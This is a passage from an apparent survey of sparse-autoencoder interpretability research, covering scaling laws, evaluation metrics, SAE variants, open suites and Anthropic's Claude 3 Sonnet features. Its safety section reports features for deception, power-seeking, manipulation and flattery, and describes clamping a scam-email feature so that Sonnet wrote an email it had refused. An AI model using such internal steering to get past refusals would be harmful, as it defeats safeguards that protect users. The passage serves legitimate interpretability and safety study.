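Gao and colleagues added an irreducible term to the formula because it fitted much better with one. They had expected the error to fall towards zero because, unlike a language model, which has an irreducible loss since text can't be predicted perfectly, a large enough SAE could in principle copy any activation exactly.

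They said they did not fully understand it. They hypothesized that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure, and that error on the less structured components falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. Random noise is the extreme case. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, error fell as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same number of dimensions. A sixteenfold increase in n would cut the error by about 10 percent at the noise rate and by about half at the GPT-2 rate. Over the range of sizes that are practical to train, the error from a noisy component would look almost constant.

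The noise experiment shows that such a component could produce the bend in the curve, but it does not show that GPT-4's activations contain one. Concepts that lie along curves or surfaces instead of single directions could also cause the bend. Other researchers have since studied the structure of the reconstruction error directly.

### Judging the features

Low reconstruction error is only an indirect sign of good features, and it can be misleading even as a measure of reconstruction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large values, often on the first token, put most of the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds 99.9 percent of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, the SAE can miss a third of the remaining variance and still have an error of only about 0.0003. Their SAEs for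 Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

Gao and colleagues saw the same kind of outlier in GPT-2 small, where in most layers the first token's activation was more than ten times as long as the others. They rescaled every activation to length one so that these tokens could not dominate the error. Delisle and Tan found that normalising the inputs greatly reduces the problem in some published dictionaries.

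Gao and colleagues proposed four measures that look beyond reconstruction.

**Downstream loss.** This measure shows how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Earlier work had usually reported the result as "loss recovered", which Rajamanoharan and colleagues define as

1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

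The "loss with zeros" is the model's loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12.0. The SAE then recovers 98 percent of the loss.

Gao and colleagues object that this baseline is too easy to beat. Replacing the residual stream with zeros removes everything the model has computed up to that layer, which makes its predictions so bad that even a poor SAE scores very well by comparison. The 16-million-feature SAE scored 98.2 percent on this measure. The researchers preferred to measure the compute needed to train a language model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE in place. This was 10 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4.

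The two figures describe the same SAE, and the contrast between them matters for any claim that features account for a model's behaviour. The part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture improved GPT-4's predictions as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost nine-tenths of its ability, because extra compute brings diminishing returns.

**Probes for known concepts.** The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks for which a good dictionary should have a relevant feature, such as judging a review's sentiment, identifying a language, or distinguishing journalists from athletes. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to one feature at a time and recorded the best result. TopK features did better than ReLU features, and both did much better than the raw axes of the residual stream.

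The scores for the GPT-4 SAEs rose during training, although training never used the labels. In the largest SAE, features for these tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. The test takes little compute, but the team found it noisy, and it depends on strong assumptions about which concepts a model should represent. A low score might mean the SAE missed a concept, or that the language model doesn't store the concept as a single feature.

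**Explanations with precision and recall.** The automated scores that Cunningham and colleagues used can reward descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" has high recall because it covers every case in which the feature activates, but low precision because it also covers many cases in which the feature does not activate. The automated method still gave it a high score. This problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are rarer and more specific.

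Measuring precision with GPT-4 would have taken a lot of compute, so the team used a less demanding method called Neuron to Graph. It starts from a passage on which the feature fires and finds the shortest ending of that passage that still activates the feature at half strength or more. It then replaces each token with padding to see whether that token matters, and turns the ones that don't into wildcards. This produces short token patterns, which the team checked on other text. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

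In GPT-2 small, features were easiest to explain when the dictionary was large and k was small. Compared with ReLU features at similar sparsity, TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall and only slightly lower precision. Because the explanation method can find only simple token patterns, a low score may mean that a feature is too abstract for the method to capture.

The team also combined this measure with downstream loss. They used the token patterns to predict the features' strengths, decoded the predicted strengths into an activation, and ran GPT-2 small with that activation. The model's predictions worsened less with larger and sparser SAEs. The patterns accounted for more of the model's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens did.

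**Sparse effects.** If a model's computation is itself sparse, a natural feature should affect only a small part of the output. The team removed one feature at a time and recorded how the score of every possible token changed at that position and later ones. They then calculated the effective share of scores affected by dividing the L1 norm of the changes by their L2 norm (the ordinary length), squaring the result, and dividing by the number of scores. For four scores, changes of (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1/4, and (1, 1, 1, 1) give 4/4.

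By this measure, removing an SAE feature from GPT-2 small affected 10 to 14 percent of the scores, while removing a raw axis of the residual stream affected 60 percent, close to the 64 percent expected for a random vector. These results are better evidence than reconstruction error that the features matter in the model's computation.

Most of these measures improved as dictionaries grew. Increasing k, the number of active features, improved the probes and the sparsity of effects but made the token-pattern explanations worse, so the choice of k depends on what the researcher wants to do with the features. Every trend broke down at k = 512 in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, because the SAE then learned many features that were active on a large share of tokens.

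### What the features looked like

Most features in the GPT-2 small SAEs seemed interpretable to the team, even on randomly chosen activations. One feature responded when an unexpected token broke a repeating pattern, and it made further breaks more likely. Another responded to text inside quotation marks, especially nested ones, and made the tokens that close them more likely. In GPT-4, the team found more complex features, including some that respond to the same concept in several languages and some that respond to technical ideas such as algebraic rings.

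Gao and colleagues set a profanity feature in GPT-2 small to negative values to see whether a feature could change the model's behaviour. The model swore much less, but still sometimes copied profanity from earlier in the text.

The two most frequently active features in GPT-2 small tracked a token's position in the passage, and were active on about 40 and 35 percent of tokens. Some of the ten most active features formed pairs with nearly opposite directions, and the less active feature in each pair seemed uninterpretable. The team suspected that training had failed to find the best solution, and that the less active feature served only to cancel its partner's false activations.

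### The remaining limits

Gao and colleagues wrote that a large fraction of the random activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough. They hoped that better methods and larger scale would fix this. Another limitation was that the passages were only 64 tokens long, which may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. They also thought there was much more to learn about which measures predict whether features will be useful in practice.

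A drawback of TopK is that it gives every token exactly k features, though a comma in a list and the key word in a legal argument probably involve different numbers of concepts. TopK SAEs also became tuned to the k used in training. When the team allowed many more features to activate afterwards, reconstruction got substantially worse. Adding a second loss term with four times as many active features largely fixed this, but made reconstruction at the original k slightly less accurate.

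### Other ways to choose the active features

Several groups have tried to avoid shrinkage while letting the number of active features vary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated SAE splits the encoder into two paths. One path, the gate, determines which features are active, and the other estimates their strengths. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't directly affect the strengths.

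In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for comparable fidelity. Each training step of a Gated SAE takes up to 50 percent more compute, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50 percent more features to make the comparison fair. Human raters, who did not know which design each feature came from, found the two kinds similarly interpretable.

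JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.4 becomes 0 and a value of 0.7 stays 0.7. Training penalises the number of active features directly, using an approximate gradient near the threshold. This penalty does not depend on the features' strengths, so it causes no shrinkage. The standard Gated SAE, whose two paths share their directions, is mathematically equivalent to an SAE with a JumpReLU encoder.

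TopK gives every token the same number of features. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) removes this constraint by keeping the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so k is only the average number per token. With two tokens and k = 2, one token might get three features and the other one. In one of the paper's SAEs, some tokens activated a single feature and others more than 80. The tokens with very few were mostly the marker that opens a text, which contains little information.

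In a BatchTopK SAE, the result for one token normally depends on the other tokens in the batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that these SAEs avoid this after training by switching to a single fixed threshold. Bussmann and colleagues estimated the threshold by averaging the smallest active value across batches.

BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. On Gemma 2 2B, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level tested, but it degraded the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the features more easily.

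*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and concludes that reconstruction alone is not enough to rank these designs. It cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4 percent of the features at k = 20 but only 23.4 percent at k = 50. Nobody knows the true number of features per token in a language model, so researchers cannot be sure of choosing k well.

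The L1 penalty also had the benefit of making the most influential features more consistent across training runs. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs several times from different random starts and checked whether the 50 features with the greatest effect on the model's predictions reappeared. In GPT-2, 100 percent did with ReLU and an L1 penalty, compared with 5.5 percent for TopK, 11 percent for Gated, 11.5 percent for JumpReLU and 17.5 percent for BatchTopK.

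They trace the difference to the dominant direction in the activations. A TopK SAE can produce the same reconstruction of this direction with one feature or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel. Using several features requires a larger total strength, so an L1 penalty discourages it. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of top features that reappeared from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent. The gap between designs was much smaller in the Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance.

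### Open suites

Gao and colleagues released their code and their SAEs for GPT-2 small, but for GPT-4 they released only a tool for viewing the features, so outside researchers could not run GPT-4's SAE on new text. Since then, several groups have trained large collections of SAEs on models with public weights. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, both released in 2024, cover the Gemma 2 family and Llama 3.1 8B. The table lists three later suites.

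| Suite | Language models | Design | Features per dictionary | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | TopK | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, and part of 8B | JumpReLU | 16,000 or 65,000 (for the 1.7B model) | 80 or 160 (for the 1.7B model) |

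In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. They provide the million-feature dictionaries only for the residual stream at four layers of each model. The suite also contains transcoders, SAE-like networks that learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. These help researchers follow a computation from one layer to the next.

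This suite reuses parts of the GPT-4 recipe. McDougall and colleagues start each encoder as the transpose of its decoder, and for the models that span several layers they use software that skips inactive features. They also penalise features that fire too often, and a strong enough penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

The Qwen team at Alibaba kept TopK for *Qwen-Scope* (2026) and trained SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. They used the auxiliary loss with the same weight of 1/32, and almost all the released SAEs had a negligible number of dead features. They also removed activations with extreme lengths from the training data. These were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a text.

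Nearly all the SAEs in Qwen-Scope are for base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Qwen3-Instruct SAE, which is trained on the assistant versions. The team used a public collection of educational web pages to make the work repeatable. They covered every layer of the two smaller models but only the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B. When the paper appeared in June 2026, they planned to release the code and weights in the following months.

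He and colleagues found that SAEs trained on attention outputs preserved the model's predictions less consistently with dictionaries of 65,000 features than with dictionaries of 16,000, when the number of active features was the same. They suggest that the larger dictionaries may have broken stable features into less consistent pieces, but they did not test this.

The widest dictionaries in these suites have about a sixteenth as many features as the one for GPT-4. The suites compensate with broader coverage, which lets researchers compare layers and test features on models they can run themselves. McDougall and colleagues note that the field still has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. They are more interested in using SAEs to debug strange model behaviour than in designing new kinds, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that the team had made fundamental research on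 such tools a lower priority.

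## Thirty-four million features from Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, a month before Gao and colleagues described their dictionary for GPT-4, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported on three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model. Bricken and colleagues' results on a one-layer model had left open whether the method would work on a model of commercial size. Templeton and colleagues paid more attention to individual features than Gao and colleagues did, examining what activates them and how the model's output changes when a researcher turns them up or down.

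### The three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer. They expected to find abstract concepts there, and an SAE takes less compute to train on the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than the MLP layers. They used the ordinary ReLU design with an L1 penalty, which shrinks feature activations, a problem that TopK avoids.

The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Each explained at least 65 percent of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. The share of dead features rose with dictionary size, from 2 percent to 35 percent to 65 percent. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live features, fewer than the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, in which 7 percent were dead.

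Templeton and colleagues set λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty, to 5. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that in an SAE for a four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 5 to 10 cut the average number of active features from 82 to 33 to 9 but increased the normalised reconstruction error from 0.10 to 0.16 to 0.25. Losses computed with different values of λ are not comparable, so the researchers chose the value that gave the most useful features on inspection.

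### Using scaling laws to plan the training

The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. The compute that trains 1 million features for 400,000 steps could instead train 4 million features for 100,000 steps. A dictionary with too few features leaves out much of what the activations contain, but adding features without adding compute means training for fewer steps, and too few steps leave many features poorly trained.

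Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with many combinations of feature count and number of training steps to find which gave the lowest loss for each compute budget. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. The best number of features and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The team extended these trends to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-feature SAE. They used a similar trend to help choose the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights.

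This procedure uses the training loss to measure a dictionary's quality. The team had found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but like Gao and colleagues, they had little confidence that the loss was the best measure.

### Specificity: does the text match the description?

Calling something "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" makes two claims. The first, specificity, is that the text concerns the bridge when the feature is active. The second, influence on behaviour, is that changing the feature's activation changes the model's output in a way related to the bridge. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a feature could respond reliably to a concept without affecting what the model does.

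To measure specificity, the team asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate how well text that activated a feature matched the feature's description, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clear match). Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which the team had chosen for their simple descriptions: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, popular tourist attractions, and transport infrastructure such as tunnels and ferries.

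Where these features were strongly active, the text consistently matched the description. Weaker activations matched less well, as in the one-layer model. For example, the bridge feature also responds weakly to other bridges and monuments, and the transport feature to assembly instructions about which through-holes to use. This may be because a weak activation represents a loose association or an uncertain guess, because the SAE separated the concepts imperfectly, or because the description is slightly wrong.

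Weak activations are also much more common than strong ones. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside researcher estimated from the published graph that fewer than 10 percent of the bridge feature's activations are strong enough to match its label. At the feature's median activation, the text is irrelevant to the bridge by the team's rubric. Templeton and colleagues were less concerned, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

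One commenter on the critique suggested weighting activations by their strength. If a feature has 90 activations of strength 1 and 10 of strength 20, the strong ones make up 10 percent of the count but 69 percent of the total strength. Which figure matters depends on how the feature is used. A researcher who wants to steer the model needs only the strong activations to fit the description. A monitor that shuts down a system whenever a "code error" feature fires would raise many false alarms, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors.

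A feature that is specific to a concept may still fail to activate when that concept is present. The team found it hard to measure how often this happens, partly because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation in every language. It also activated on photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

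Some features respond to more abstract concepts. One was active in a short Python program from the point where a variable name was misspelled as "rihgt". It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme programs, but not in an English sentence. Further tests showed that it also responds to division by zero, invalid arguments and several other faults. The team concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though they suspected that many other features represent errors too.

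Another feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on "bar" when a program defines "bar" to return x + y, but not when "bar" returns x × y. It even fires when "bar" only calls another function that adds. Since the name is arbitrary, the feature must depend on what the function does.

### Influence: what happens when researchers clamp a feature

To test influence, Templeton and colleagues clamped features, which means holding a feature at a fixed value while the model runs. At each token position, they changed the activation x to

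x′ = x + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the feature's current activation, dᵢ is its direction (of length one), and c is the chosen value. The rest of the model's activation stays the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. The researchers expressed c as a multiple of the feature's highest observed activation in the SAE's training data. If that maximum is 5, clamping an inactive feature to 10 times its maximum adds 50dᵢ at every position.

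| Feature | Clamped to | Effect on Sonnet's output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × maximum | The model describes itself as the bridge |
| Code error | 3 × maximum | An error message follows a correct program |
| Code error | −5 × maximum | A faulty program gets the output it would have had without the fault |
| Addition | 5 × maximum | The model gives 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
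| AI assistant | −2 × maximum | Asked who it is, the model answers that it is a person |

In its explanation of the addition example, the model also described the function as returning a sum. With a slightly different prompt, clamping the code-error feature to a negative value made the model rewrite the faulty program correctly, though this result was sensitive to the prompt's exact wording.

Anthropic put the model from the bridge example online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model had no special instructions or extra training, only a change to its internal activations. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

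The researchers had described these features using only text on which the features were active, then steered the model on prompts where they were inactive. The match between description and effect is therefore evidence for the descriptions. However, the researchers usually had to clamp a feature to a value outside its normal range to get an interesting effect. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because a feature is normally active together with several related ones, while they changed only one at a time. At around 100 times a feature's maximum activation, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

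Results like these show the effect of forcing a feature to an extreme, but not how much the feature contributes at its ordinary strength. In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Jack Lindsey tried smaller changes in a four-layer model. He set active features to zero or doubled them, then compared the increase in loss with the effect of control changes of similar size. The preliminary results suggested that the features affect the model's predictions considerably more than chance would explain.

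The published steering examples were also individual successes. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics and measured its answers to multiple-choice questions. General-knowledge scores changed little for steering factors between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. Within that range, strengthening a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percent, as the feature's description would suggest.

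Other effects were harder to predict. The same anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9 percent. A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent. Two features connected with neutrality and multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories tested, with little loss of accuracy. The team sampled only ten answers per question, so the smaller differences are uncertain. They concluded that the effects of steering with a feature can't be reliably predicted from the contexts in which it activates.

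More recent work separates specificity and influence even more clearly. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner compare two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both features respond to the word "green" in similar contexts and promote similar output tokens. When the model was asked about the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed its answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second changed nothing. But suppressing the second feature did change the colour code that the model gave for green on web pages into the code for blue.

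The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature in each group affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features from most to least likely to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw the text that most activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one connects to. The researchers made the groups deliberately difficult, but the groups show that two features can have nearly the same description and quite different effects.

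### Are the features just neurons?

The residual stream collects the output of all the earlier MLP layers. An SAE feature could therefore be a copy of a single neuron in one of those layers, in which case researchers could study the neuron directly. To check, Templeton and colleagues measured the correlation between a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary and every neuron in every earlier layer. For 82 percent of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers also inspected the best-matching neurons for some of the features and found that the neuron and the feature had almost nothing in common.

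*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a correlation of 0.3 as surprisingly high. In a simulation with random activations, the best match among many neurons was below 0.02. But real neurons and features respond to the same text, so some correlation is expected, and a neuron can correlate with a feature far above chance and still be a poor substitute for it. A neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variance in a feature's activation. The objection is stronger for the other 18 percent of features, whose best matches exceed 0.3.

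The team also compared how easy features and neurons are to interpret. In an automated test of descriptions using Claude 3 Opus, 100 random features scored significantly higher on average than 100 random neurons. Features also scored higher on the specificity rubric than neurons in the layer just before the SAE. Because these comparisons used random samples, they are better evidence about the whole dictionary than the bridge or code-error examples.

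Features whose directions lie close together tend to have related meanings. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park are further away. The features around an immunology feature form separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, with legal immunity some distance from the rest.

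### Which concepts get a feature

Sonnet can name all the London boroughs and many streets in a lot of them. Yet in the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. The model evidently represents many things that have no feature of their own in the dictionary.

Their search worked as follows:

1. Give Sonnet a short phrase that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
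2. Take the five features that are most active on the last token.
3. Have Sonnet write a description of what each feature responds to.
4. Ask a person whether any of the descriptions specifically picks out the concept.

The raters were fairly strict. A description such as "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just passed, but one that mentioned Feynman only as an example did not.

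The team applied the same method to chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name occurred in text like the SAE's training data. Dictionaries with more live features included rarer concepts, and the cut-off was similar in all four groups. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below

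1 / (number of live features)

The largest dictionary has about 12 million live features, so a concept must occur at least once in roughly 12 million tokens to get a feature. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. If 65 percent of the features were again dead, the researchers would have to train nearly 3 billion, about 85 times as many as in their largest dictionary.

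Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, a pattern in which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. The rarest concept in a dictionary of the n most common would then have a frequency proportional to 1/n. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, learning ten times as many features would take ten times as much training data.

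A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction through a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. Searching for a dedicated feature is therefore a stricter test than checking whether the dictionary captures the concept at all.

The SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so the team could not tell which of the two determined the cut-off. A later experiment showed that the SAE's data matters even when the language model stays the same. In the September 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues note that the 34-million-feature dictionary had few features specific to biological weapons. They added artificially generated text on the subject to the SAE's training data, and the new SAE had more features specific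 to it. Researchers who know which topics they care about can thus get better coverage without a vastly larger dictionary, though this doesn't help with concepts that nobody thought to include.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* asks whether an SAE can be relied on to find any particular important feature. Templeton and colleagues had listed safety-related features from their smallest and largest dictionaries. For the 22 listed from the smallest, the critic found only seven rough counterparts among those listed from the largest. A commenter replied that the list was not meant to be complete and that a proper search would probably find more. The count is therefore weak evidence that the larger SAE lacked the unmatched features. Feature splitting also complicates comparisons between dictionaries. For example, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary splits into eleven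 narrower ones in the largest.

### Following an inference about Kobe Bryant

Besides clamping features to unusual values to see the effect, Templeton and colleagues asked which features, at their normal strengths, matter for a particular answer. They gave Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To answer "Sacramento", a model has to take intermediate steps that aren't in the prompt, connecting Bryant with a team or city, the city with California, and California with its capital.

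The most direct test is ablation. The researchers set one feature to zero at one token position, ran the rest of the model, and measured how far the score for "Sacramento" fell relative to the score for "Albany", Sonnet's most likely wrong answer among capitals that are a single token. This requires a separate run for every active feature at every position. Attribution is a faster approximation:

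attribution = fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

The vector g is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which measures how quickly the difference changes as the activation moves in each direction. Its dot product with dᵢ gives the effect of one unit of the feature, and multiplying by the feature's strength, fᵢ, estimates its total effect. If a feature has strength 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the difference, its attribution is 2, so removing it should reduce Sacramento's lead by about 2. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the feature's strength, which is not exactly true in a network with nonlinear layers.

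The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles, and the Los Angeles Lakers (Bryant's team). Ranking features by attribution gave the same five in a slightly different order. Researchers would have struggled to find them by looking for the most active features, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation strength across the prompt, the California feature 97th, and the Los Angeles feature 162nd.

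Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. Across this prompt and one other, the ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation strength. The most active features on a token are therefore a poor guide to why the model gave its answer.

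These features might have influenced the answer to any question about Bryant. To check, the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, a question whose expected answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as one would expect if they help only when the question is about a state.

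In the other prompt, John said he wanted to be alone, and the model was asked how he felt. The two features that contributed most to the answer "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. So by the middle layer, the model had partly inferred John's mood but was still using what he had said.

Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared the correct answer with a different wrong one, the method sometimes highlighted features related to trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, the important features represented only the words of the prompt or the upcoming output. They suspected that the relevant steps in those cases happened before or after the middle layer. The experiment shows that the intermediate concepts affect the answer, but because all the features come from a single layer, it doesn't show how one concept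 leads to the next.

### Features connected with safety

Anthropic did this work mainly for safety, so the team searched for features that could be relevant to harmful behaviour. They ran Sonnet on prompts about a subject and looked for features that were active on all of them but inactive on contrasting prompts. They found features for deception, power-seeking, manipulation, flattery, social bias, security flaws in code, and criminal or dangerous activities. Several respond to both concrete cases and general discussion. A feature for insecure code, for instance, also responds to images of people bypassing security measures.

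Clamping many of these features changed the model's output. Normally, when a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet replied that it was an old idiom. When a feature for sycophantic praise was clamped to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet called the user an unmatched genius. Sonnet also refused by default to write a scam email, but wrote one when a feature for scam emails was clamped.

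In another test, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word. It replied that it had, although a transformer can't remove a word from the text it is reading. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflict was active. When the team clamped that feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and said it could not forget. A feature for openness and honesty had the same effect. Nobody had to specify in advance that internal conflict would be relevant, which the team sees as an advantage of SAEs over methods that begin with a chosen concept. In a small comparison, features steered the model successfully in five of seven cases where a direction computed from a few examples was less effective.

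Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of such features, and they distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. A model trained on many stories about betrayal and killer robots needs to represent those ideas to predict the text. A deception feature may be active because the model is processing a spy novel, and a feature for dangerous AI may be active because the model is writing that it tries to be harmless.

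When the team asked Sonnet how it felt or what was going on in its head, features for robots, ghosts, entrapment and self-aware AI were among the most active. This suggests that Sonnet's representation of an AI assistant draws on familiar stories about AI, but it does not show that the model has hidden goals or is conscious. The team claimed only that the features are plausibly useful for safety, and left for later work the questions of when they are active in practice and whether anyone can use them reliably.

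### Limits

Some limits came from the SAEs' training text, which included none of the user-assistant conversations that Anthropic had used to train Sonnet as an assistant. Templeton and colleagues considered this easy to change and were more concerned about three other problems.

The team had no ground truth to aim for, so they could not tell whether they had struck the right balance between reconstruction error and sparsity. When they tried a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, the numerical measures they used as proxies improved but the features became less interpretable, and they did not know why.

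Another problem is cross-layer superposition. Training gives a model little reason to keep each concept within one layer, so several layers may each contribute part of a concept. Because the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs, an SAE at the middle layer can recover a concept that earlier layers have built together. But if later layers supply the rest, the SAE has access to only part of the concept, and its description of the concept may be wrong. Templeton and colleagues considered this problem fundamental and did not know how to solve it.

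The remaining problem is compute. The team thought their dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude too small, even for the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total number of features and were unsure whether the idea of a total made sense. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet had, which they considered unworkable. They called for SAEs that take much less compute to run or can learn rare features from fewer examples.

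## The view that features are tools for exploration, not the model's own units

Templeton and colleagues concluded that existing methods cannot feasibly find every feature in a large model. If they are right, this is a serious obstacle to listing all of the model's own units. It matters less on the more modest view that an SAE is worth having if it helps people find or do something, whether or not its features are the model's true parts. Even an incomplete set of features can point a researcher to a concept nobody had thought to look for.

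The modest view is also easier to test. Nobody has a list of a model's true units to check a dictionary against, but researchers can measure whether an SAE beats other methods at a task. The usual alternatives, linear probes and steering vectors, are simple. A linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in activation space best indicates a concept. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to strengthen a concept, or subtracts to weaken it. Both take little compute, but the researcher has to choose the concept first.

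### Known and unknown concepts

By 2025, some researchers were reporting that SAEs performed worse than such methods, while others were using SAEs to make discoveries. Peng and colleagues argue that the two groups were working on different kinds of tasks. A researcher who wants to detect whether a text mentions dogs, or to make a chatbot less sycophantic, has already chosen a concept, whereas one who asks what makes people click on a headline still has to find it. In their view, SAEs may be the weaker choice for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones.

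A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher cannot say in advance that it answers the question. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks. Training a probe for surprise would require labelled examples, and nobody would label them without already suspecting that surprise mattered. An SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts that is short enough to search and specific enough to be informative.

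Flaws in a feature also matter less for discovery than for detection. Suppose a feature misses 40 of every 100 headlines that express surprise. It can still suggest the idea of surprise to a researcher, who can then have a language model label every headline for surprise and test whether the labels predict clicks, without using the feature again. This test catches false leads, though it can't recover a concept that no feature suggested.

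### Detecting a named concept

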